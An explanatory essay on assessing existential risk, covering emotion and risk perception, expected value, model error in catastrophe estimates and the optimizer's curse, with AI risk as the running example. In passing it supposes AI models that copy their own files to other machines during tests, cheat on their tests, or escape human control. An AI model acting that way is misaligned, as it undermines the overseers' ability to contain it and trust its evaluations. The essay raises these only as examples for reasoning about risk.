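# Judging existential risks by outcomes alone: when to set emotions aside

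## What it means to put emotions aside and count only outcomes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who study such risks worry mostly about nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence. The definition covers more than extinction because some futures with survivors might be about as bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the examples of a permanent world dictatorship and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. She also points out that philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be, and that some doubt it would be bad at all.

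People who argue about existential risks, including both camps in the debate about AI, often tell each other to put their feelings aside and consider only outcomes. In its survey of that debate, Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen dismissing the fear of extinction by AI as "a full-blown moral panic". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of that extinction, tells his readers to "shut up and multiply" when lives are at stake. Their views are so far apart that they can hardly both have reached them by following this advice alone.

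### Four instructions inside one slogan

Part of the trouble is that the advice runs together four instructions, and a person can follow some of them and refuse the rest:

- keep feelings out of the estimate of how probable the disaster is;
- keep feelings out of the judgement of how bad it would be;
- count nothing except outcomes;
- rank the options by expected value.

"Feelings" here means what psychologists call affect, the good or bad feeling a person attaches to a thing, including fear and dread. Affect should stay out of a probability estimate because how someone feels about an asteroid has no effect on its path. In *Feeling Rational*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who believes that a goblin in the closet ties his shoelaces together. Whether the discovery makes him angry or leaves him calm, he should expect to find the same thing when he opens the door. The essay treats calm as just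 another emotional state. Someone who stays calm as a hot iron approaches his face, because he wrongly thinks it is cool, is as mistaken as someone who fears a cool one. The instruction to set feelings aside therefore applies to complacency as much as to panic, and feeling no alarm about AI does not make a person's estimate better. The instruction can be read strictly, so that no feeling may ever enter the estimate, or loosely, so that a feeling may count as evidence if it tends to go with the facts, as an experienced nurse's unease about a patient might.

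Keeping feelings out of the valuation is a separate requirement. A person who dreads nuclear war more than a pandemic should not conclude from that dread alone that the war would be worse. The judge sets aside only their own feelings and still counts the terror and grief of the people in the disaster, because those are part of the outcome. The classic utilitarians, who held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone, even thought that pleasure and pain were the only things that made an outcome good or bad, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*.

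Counting only outcomes means adopting consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a promise. For a classic utilitarian, having made a promise is not in itself a reason to keep it, and breaking it is wrong only because of the later effects on people. But consequentialists disagree about which outcomes are good or bad. Some add friendship, freedom or fairness to pleasure, and some treat violations of rights as bad outcomes to minimise. Deciding to consider only outcomes therefore leaves open most questions about what is valuable, and it is easy to bring in values without noticing. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual argument for delay looks utilitarian but depends on deeper moral assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian.

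When nobody knows which outcome will occur, options can be ranked by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a page of an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares two charities that cost the same. One is certain to save one patient. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for the first and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A consequentialist who cares only about lives could still reject this way of ranking options, because the second charity has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

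An act's likely outcome can also differ from its actual one. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes the best actual outcome as the goal, and choosing the best expected outcome as the means to it. Its example is a person who saves a baby without knowing that the baby is Hitler. The actual consequences are terrible, yet it would be odd to blame the rescuer. Popular puzzles in moral philosophy tend to hide this difference because they stipulate what each choice will lead to. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) complains that the trolley problem (a runaway trolley, and a bystander who can divert it so that it kills fewer people) has crowded out questions of crash risk and uncertainty in the debate about driverless cars. His complaint applies with more force to extinction, because nobody faces a choice in which one option is certain to cause it.

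A person who follows all four instructions is using the outcomes-only method. They judge a risk by how likely each possible outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and they give no independent weight to feelings, rights or rules.

### Emotion and outcome-counting vary independently

A person who judges by outcomes alone can be emotional or unemotional, and so can a person who believes in rules.

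| | Counts only outcomes | Accepts duties that hold whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lets feelings play a part | An engineer cares only about preventing deaths. A design makes her uneasy, her unease has often come before a real fault, and so she raises her estimate of an accident. | A citizen feels outrage at the idea of trading a life for money, and refuses every such trade. |
| Leaves feelings out | An official multiplies lives by probabilities and funds the programme with the highest product. | A judge with no sympathy for either party holds a man to his promise because he made it. |

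Yudkowsky is closer to the engineer than to the official. In *Feeling Rational* he describes picturing the tens of billions of deaths in human history, and he concludes that it is rational to feel strongly about them. A program that applies duties is an example of the judge's position, since it has no fear or other emotion to put aside. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) aims to write such a program for machines that make moral decisions, using the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most associated with strict duty.

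Accusing someone of being emotional is different from accusing them of ignoring consequences, and evidence for one accusation is not evidence for the other. A person can tremble while speaking and still be right about the expected deaths, or speak calmly while applying a rule they would follow whatever the outcome.

Removing emotion from an argument does not remove moral intuition from it. A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other judgements, and it may or may not be emotional. Bedke's *Moral Intuition* starts with a doctor who has one dose of a drug and six patients who will die without it. One patient needs the whole dose and the other five need a fifth each. Many readers will find it obvious, without feeling much emotion, that the doctor may save the five. Moral theorists standardly test their theories against judgements like this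 one.

Judging by outcomes alone also requires intuitions. The critic Paul Gowder raised this as an objection to Yudkowsky, who largely accepts it in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. Yudkowsky replies that removing all intuitions would leave only a rock, because there would be nothing else to argue from. He claims that some intuitions survive reflection better than others. He trusts people's intuitions about goals, such as that saving more lives is better, much more than their intuitions about how to reach those goals when large numbers and probabilities are involved.

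### A taxi at an opening bridge

In simple cases, this care makes no difference. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

Four people are in the car, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The jump would save each of them five minutes, or 20 minutes in total. On average, one person would die for every 25 such jumps, which would save 500 minutes altogether. A passenger who accepted the offer on these terms would have to think a human life is worth less than a little over eight hours of waiting.

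A passenger who recoils without doing this calculation will also refuse. Fear, calculation and most rules about endangering other people all lead to the same answer, so the example cannot show which of them to trust. Fear and calculation can lead to different answers when the risk is much smaller. Häggström also considers a milder manoeuvre whose chance of a fatal accident is 10⁻³⁰, and says he would not object, because he runs far greater risks whenever he crosses a street. A passenger who finds any chance of losing his family unbearable would still refuse. Calculation is the better guide here, since that passenger accepted a much larger risk by getting into the taxi.

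### Why people find the method attractive

Yudkowsky's case for multiplying outcomes by their probabilities focuses on choices where feeling and arithmetic give different answers. In *Feeling Moral*, the book version of a 2008 essay, he offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people, he reports, take the certain 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. But most people gamble when he describes the same choice as one between 100 people dying for certain and a 10% chance that 500 die. The outcomes and probabilities are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain why people's preference changes.

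This is a strong argument against trusting the first reaction. It is a weaker argument for expected value, because a person who chose the certain option under both descriptions would be consistent. To support expected value, Yudkowsky adds the premise that each further life saved matters as much as the last. The premise is plausible, and many people who dislike his tone would accept it, but it doesn't follow from multiplication.

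Yudkowsky has better evidence that people's feelings track numbers poorly. In an experiment by two Israeli psychologists, which he takes from Paul Slovic, people could give money towards treating one sick child or a group of eight. The sum needed was the same, but people gave far more for the single child, though few would argue that one child is worth more than eight. Yudkowsky thinks that attention to one child arouses more emotion than attention spread over eight.

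Governments use a version of this method in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's costs and benefits in a common unit, usually money. Many people find it offensive to put a price on lives, but they still have to choose between lives and money. Yudkowsky compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending it on mosquito nets that would prevent some 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 a child. He also tells of researchers who worked out a project's cost per life saved and recommended it to a government agency as good value. The agency rejected the report, saying that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project. He names neither the agency nor the researchers, so the story is only an illustration, but it illustrates a real mistake, because refusing to put a value on lives did not help the people the project would have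 saved.

The method also offers some protection against self-interest. *Introduction*, a chapter on moral methodology in the same online textbook, suggests imagining the choice from behind a "veil of ignorance", where a person knows how each option affects everyone but not which of them he is. If he had an equal chance of being anyone, it would seem prudent to prefer the option with the most well-being overall. None of this settles what to do when the option with the highest total still seems monstrous. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether such a clash reveals a problem with utilitarianism or with human intuitions. The experiments on framing and on the eight children do not answer that for every intuition.

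### Four questions for whoever has to judge

Anyone judging an existential risk, or someone else's argument about one, faces four questions. How likely is the catastrophe? How bad would it be? What is it worth doing to avoid it? Who may do what, including who may run the risk?

In the taxi, all four questions have easy answers. The probability is 1%, the loss is four lives, five minutes is too small a benefit to justify the risk, and the driver has asked his passengers. Häggström tells the story to compare it with the decision that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He lists three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are vastly greater, with eight billion lives at risk and benefits worth far more than five minutes. And Altman had asked few or none of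 those eight billion people. Häggström thinks that all three differences call for more restraint than the taxi case does. That seems right about permission but is less clear about probability, because without a reliable estimate the risk could be below 1% as well as above it. His conclusion also relies on his own judgement that the risk from AI is already at double-digit percentages.

The outcomes-only method does not work equally well for judging how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. The demand to keep fear out of estimates of likelihood seems reasonable, at least in its loose form, but the method also requires a numerical probability to multiply. Ethics Unwrapped concludes that the evidence about AI is too thin for a "truly informed utilitarian judgment". Counting how bad a catastrophe would be gives a figure for deaths among the living, but does not settle whether to include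 lives that may never begin.

Expected value was designed to measure how much it is worth to avoid a risk, but even for that purpose it can be unreliable. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He would give that figure very serious weight, but he would not forbid the risk on that basis alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether anyone should multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He did not have this doubt about the taxi, where the probability was one in a hundred and the loss was four people.

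A strict consequentialist uses the answers to the other three questions to decide who may do what. On this view, a person may run the risk if doing so has the best expected outcome. Others think that the people in danger must first have agreed. Even a strict consequentialist may want companies and governments to follow fixed rules, because the standard that makes a decision right can differ from the procedure people use to make it. Someone can therefore estimate the danger without emotion, count every life in the valuation, and still deny that a company's chief executive may take the gamble for everyone else.

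## Estimating the likelihood: when a feeling carries information

An engineer whose unease has often come before a real fault can work out how much it should raise her estimate of the risk. Suppose she has felt uneasy about 60% of the designs that later failed and 10% of the designs that held up, and that 5% of all designs fail. Before she looks at a new design, the odds of failure are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. She is six times as likely to feel uneasy about a bad design as about a good one, so her unease multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. If the design leaves her calm, the probability falls to about 2%.

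A colleague of hers feels uneasy about 40% of sound designs and 40% of faulty ones. His unease doesn't change the odds that a design is faulty, so he should ignore it. A rule against ever using feelings in estimates would make her estimates worse but wouldn't harm his. Someone who fears extinction, or feels no fear of it, needs to know whether that reaction is informative, like her unease, or uninformative, like his.

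### How a feeling becomes an estimate

The affect heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes how it works. Over the years, a person attaches good and bad feelings to the things she meets or hears about. If someone asks her how risky nuclear power is, she doesn't have the accident statistics she would need for a proper answer, but a feeling about nuclear power comes to her at once, so she answers from that. If the feeling is bad, she calls the risk high. Asked next how useful nuclear power is, she relies on the same feeling and calls the benefit low.

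This account predicts that people will judge riskier activities to be less beneficial. In reality, riskier activities are probably more beneficial on average, if the two are related at all, because societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

To test the account, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles and pesticides. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis, and the rest had unlimited time. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −0.12 in the group with unlimited time and −0.37 in the hurried group. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. The difference between the groups was smaller, and only borderline significant, when the researchers instead correlated each student's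 own ratings across the items.

Their other experiment gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. But even when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in only 45% of cases.

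Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the text experiment with a much larger sample, 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and the finding held. Reading that a technology had high risks lowered people's ratings of its benefits by about one point out of ten, and reading that it had high benefits lowered their ratings of its risks by about 0.6. Reading that it had few benefits, however, did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the link between perceived risks and benefits. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or they may judge by whichever examples come to mind.

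Whatever the cause, the error matters for judging AI. A reader who has just learned that an AI system could cure many diseases may lower their estimate of the danger, even though the cures don't make the system less likely to escape human control. It can be legitimate to infer that AI reduces some other risk, such as a pandemic, but that effect needs a separate estimate.

### Fear and anger push in different directions

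Bad feelings can raise or lower estimates of danger, so a judge cannot correct for them by lowering every frightening estimate. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided gambles, while angry people, much like happy people, gave optimistic estimates and accepted gambles. They explain this by the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger, and the uncertainty and lack of control that come with fear.

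The attacks of 11 September 2001 provided a case outside the laboratory. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), Americans who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than those who were mainly afraid, and the angry group supported tougher policies.

The evidence is weaker than the fame of the 2001 paper suggests. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the original four experiments with 780 Americans. They found the predicted pattern for general optimism, good events, and events whose certainty and controllability were unclear, but not for bad events or willingness to gamble. In a draft, they note that some of the original results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Lu and colleagues measured how fearful or angry people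 generally are rather than making anyone afraid, so their results show only associations.

Extinction is a bad event, which counts against applying the theory to it, but how certain or controllable it is remains unclear, which counts in favour. So these studies give no good reason to assume that a frightened person's estimate of its likelihood is too high, let alone to work out by how much. They do give some reason to ask about anger as well as fear, because someone furious with AI companies, or with the people who warn about them, may feel more certain about the future than the evidence justifies.

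### When the probability drops out

Strong feelings can also make people react to a possible outcome with little regard for how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most chose the money when both prizes were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each prize had only a 1% chance. Lowering both chances equally should not have changed which option was better.

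In another of their experiments, students said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical price was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%. The typical price to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 to $18 with the same increase in probability.

The shock and the $20 may differ in how bad they are as well as in how much emotion they arouse, and later researchers tried to separate the two. As Makani et al. (2024) describe it, a team led by Thorsten Pachur asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid medication side effects such as memory loss, then used each student's prices to build matching choices about money. Makani et al. count this among several laboratory studies in which people chose less well when the outcomes aroused strong feelings.

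The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when people feel intense emotion, they focus on the bad outcome and not on how likely it is. He says large differences in probability still affect what they do, but much less than standard theory predicts. He ran an experiment on the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Among people who read a vivid description of the disease, the typical amount they would pay to remove the risk was the same when the stated risk was ten times higher.

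In these experiments the researchers supplied the probability, and the students neglected it when they chose. We therefore learn more from them about how people use an estimate than about how they form one. Nobody supplies a probability of extinction, so people have to estimate it themselves, and someone who has been picturing the worst case may think it more likely because the picture is strong. None of the experiments tested this, but it would be surprising if people who pay little attention to a printed number were more careful when they had to produce one.

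Neglecting probability can be deadly. After September 2001, many Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 extra people had died, more than the number of passengers on the four hijacked planes. In a later paper, he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths in the year after the attacks. Other researchers have argued that stress made people drive worse, especially near New York, so avoiding planes may not explain all of these deaths. Still, anyone could have checked their fear against long public records of flying and driving, but no such records exist for extinction.

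### People who feel less

So far the evidence is mostly against relying on feelings. The best-known evidence for it comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that links decisions to emotion. Many of them scored well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings to people's images of possible outcomes. In Finucane and colleagues' summary of the theory, a bad feeling attached to an outcome works as an alarm, and people who lack such feelings make worse decisions.

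Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, using what became known as the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and turns over 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. In two of the decks every card pays $100, but ten cards also carry $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. In the other two every card pays $50, and ten cards carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players came to prefer the $50 decks, while patients with prefrontal damage kept returning to the $100 decks despite their losses.

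In a 1997 study, the same group measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, at a stage when they could not yet say what was wrong with it. The patients never showed this increase. If this finding is right, the healthy players got information from a feeling before they had worked out why the deck was bad.

Later work makes this interpretation doubtful. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned healthy players in more detail during the game. Players who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily hint. In the original task, the bad decks start with several wins, so players have to learn to like them and then change their minds. When Fellows and Farah (2005) moved the losses nearer to the top, patients with the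 same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble reversing a preference, which is a narrower problem than lacking a sense of danger.

Less emotion can even be an advantage. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. Each invested dollar returned $2.50 if the participant won the toss and nothing if they lost, so investing was worth $1.25 on average (0.5 × $2.50), compared with the $1 they kept by not investing. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

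Fifteen participants with damage to brain regions involved in emotion invested in 84% of rounds and finished with $25.70 on average. Nineteen healthy participants invested in 58% and finished with $22.80. The gap was widest just after a losing toss, when the healthy participants invested only about 40% of the time and the patients invested as often as before. Seven other patients, whose brain damage did not affect emotion, behaved much like the healthy group, so brain damage in itself does not explain the result. However, the groups were small, and the coin favoured the player, so even reckless investing would tend to do well.

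The results of the two games conflict less than they seem to. In the card game, players' feelings about a deck came from drawing cards from it, so those feelings could summarize real experience. In the coin game, players already knew the odds, and feeling bad about a lost toss gave them no information about the next one. Feelings about extinction fit neither game well, because nobody knows the odds and nobody has experienced human extinction.

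### What a trustworthy intuition needs

Two psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of this question tried to settle when a feeling of knowing deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident judges. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts who make good decisions quickly without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions:

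- the environment is regular enough that the cues a person notices really do go with what happens next;
- the person has had long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests detect it, because sick babies show regular signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and feedback, but the cues available to them predict very little.

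Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who was known for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. He must have been very sure of his judgment. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is any good.

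An engineer who has watched hundreds of components fail or survive may well meet both conditions for that component. Nobody meets them for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to learn from it. Our survival so far is weak feedback, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. This applies equally to a bad feeling about AI and a good feeling that things will work out.

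But most arguments about extinction have several steps, and experts do get feedback on some of them. A researcher who has trained many AI models may have a reliable sense of whether a new one will cheat on its tests. She has no comparable sense of whether governments would notice in time, or whether people would recover control after losing it. It seems reasonable to let her unease affect the estimate for the first step but not the others. Anyone judging the risk should ask which step an expert's gut feeling is about, because people easily mistake expertise in building a technology for expertise in how the world would respond to it.

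### Why a calm estimate can be too low

Emotion can lead people to underestimate a danger, although most warnings about emotion in this field assume that it makes them overestimate it. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples, which is called the availability heuristic. Sunstein gives the example of insurance. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade. Similarly, people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, because another flood feels less likely as memories fade, even though forgetting doesn't change the risk.

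Nobody remembers an extinction, so this habit should lower estimates of its likelihood. But films about killer robots supply images of one, which may raise one person's estimate and lead another to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Neither reaction is based on evidence. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using the habit deliberately, since people protect themselves more when reminded of times when things actually went wrong. That may be good advice for getting people to act, but a reminder chosen to alarm them does not make their estimates more accurate.

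A person's feelings can also lag behind their own estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had already written a long report that treated catastrophe from advanced AI as a serious possibility, but he did not fully believe it at a gut level. The danger began to feel real only as he saw more capable systems, though his explicit view had already allowed for such progress. If he expected these systems, their arrival should not have moved him much.

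Carlsmith's point rests on the rule of probability that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% but thinks there is an 80% chance that they will soon see AI systems impressive enough to raise their estimate to 30%. The average of their later estimates is then at least 0.8 × 30% = 24%, so 10% is too low given their own expectations. They could consistently expect a small rise. If the same systems would raise the estimate only to 12%, and it would otherwise fall to 2%, the average is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%.

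The rule reveals an inconsistency but doesn't show which number to change. The 10% may be too low, or impressive systems might shake the person without justifying 30%. A sceptic could add that people are right to feel distrust towards long arguments about unprecedented events, because such arguments often turn out to be mistaken. That is a reasonable basis for lowering an estimate, but it is a claim about the arguments' track record, which a sceptic can state openly for others to examine. The gut feeling adds no further evidence, because it wasn't formed by experience with extinction.

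### Checks a judge can run

The same lack of feedback means nobody can show that the following checks improve estimates of extinction risk. But each is aimed at a kind of error described above and takes a few minutes.

- Rewrite the evidence without the vivid detail, and estimate again. "The model copied its own files to another machine in 3 of 100 test runs" should have the same effect as a dramatic account of the same runs. If the number moves, the wording moved it. The rewritten version has to keep every fact that bears on the probability, since a detailed account of how a disaster would unfold sometimes contains real evidence.
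- Write down the risk before reading about the benefits. If that is too late, ask someone who has read only the material on risk, and compare.
- Ask what the feeling has predicted before. The engineer could list the last twenty designs that made her uneasy and say what became of them. Someone who can't make such a list should treat the feeling as the second engineer treats his.
- Try a different number. If a warning would sound just as compelling with a probability of 1 in 10,000 as with 1 in 10, it is the outcome that is doing the persuading.
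- Imagine that the next advance you expect has already happened. Should it change your estimate? If so, and if you are nearly sure that it is coming, most of the change belongs in today's estimate.
- Run the same checks on reassuring arguments. A calm reader should ask whether they have evidence that the danger is small, or only no memory of anything like it.

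## Checking whether the probabilities can bear a calculation

Someone can keep emotion out of an estimate and still get it badly wrong. In 1954, American weapons designers calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons, and its fallout killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat. The designers' model had left out the reactions of the bomb's lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

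Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to warn anyone who calculates the risk of a catastrophe. They argue that the probability an expert states is really the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. The argument may be unsound because the expert chose the wrong theory, left something out of the model, or made an arithmetic mistake.

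### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for the argument's being sound, and ¬A for its being flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The probability of catastrophe is the sum of two products: the chance that the argument is sound times the probability of catastrophe if it is sound, and the chance that the argument is flawed times the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed.

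Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand if it did. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

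A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake could kill someone, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

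The risk given a flaw is much harder to estimate. If the reader puts it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only about two in a billion. The formula can't produce a good estimate when this risk is unknown, but it shows which figure needs support.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure would be higher, but it lowers an estimate close to certainty. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw is 5%, the total risk is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 71%. An estimate of 10% could move either way. With a 40% chance of a flaw, it falls to 6.4% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and rises to 18% if that risk is 30%.

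Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out.

They tried the formula on particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One team used this to put the risk from a collider in New York below two in a billion per year. The team's argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

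The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so on their figures the flaw had not hidden any danger, though nobody could have known that before finding the flaw.

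Experts can reduce the chance of a fatal flaw by adding independent arguments. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes did not evaporate and were dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger would be real only if both arguments failed. Even so, a very small figure deserves suspicion. One of the physicists spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

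### Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists had to check whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

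When nitrogen nuclei in very hot air collide and react, they release energy that heats the surrounding air, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. The physicists compared the two rates. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature the bomb could produce, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed a very high rate. They made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and the losses still exceeded the gains.

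In 1946, after the United States had already exploded several bombs, three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in a report. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the argument's complexity and lack of satisfactory experimental foundations made further work "highly desirable".

Their pessimistic assumptions protected well against wrong inputs. If nitrogen turned out to react less readily than they assumed, the real danger would be smaller. But pessimism about known quantities doesn't protect against a process that the model leaves out, and eight years later the designers of Castle Bravo left one out. The request for further work in the 1946 report suggests that they understood this. They also had well-tested laws for how hot matter loses energy, whereas people estimating the risk from AI have no comparable law for how an AI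 system more capable than people would behave.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

People who compare several risks, or several ways to reduce them, usually act on the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates each option's value with a random error that is equally likely to be too high or too low and has a typical size (a standard deviation) of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimate.

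Smith and Winkler also gave an unintended example of model error. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they reported that a mistake in their simulation had produced wrong numbers in another part of the original paper, though the pattern they had described still held.

A donor who estimates the value of twenty projects to reduce extinction risk and funds the one with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to achieve less than estimated. Similarly, a company that commissions several safety analyses and relies on the most reassuring one may underestimate the danger. Relying on instinct doesn't avoid the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that someone who informally compares funding options is also picking a winner from uncertain impressions.

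Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. A beer-rating website handles the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. If restaurants had the same average, this method would give the new one a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97 and the older one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70.

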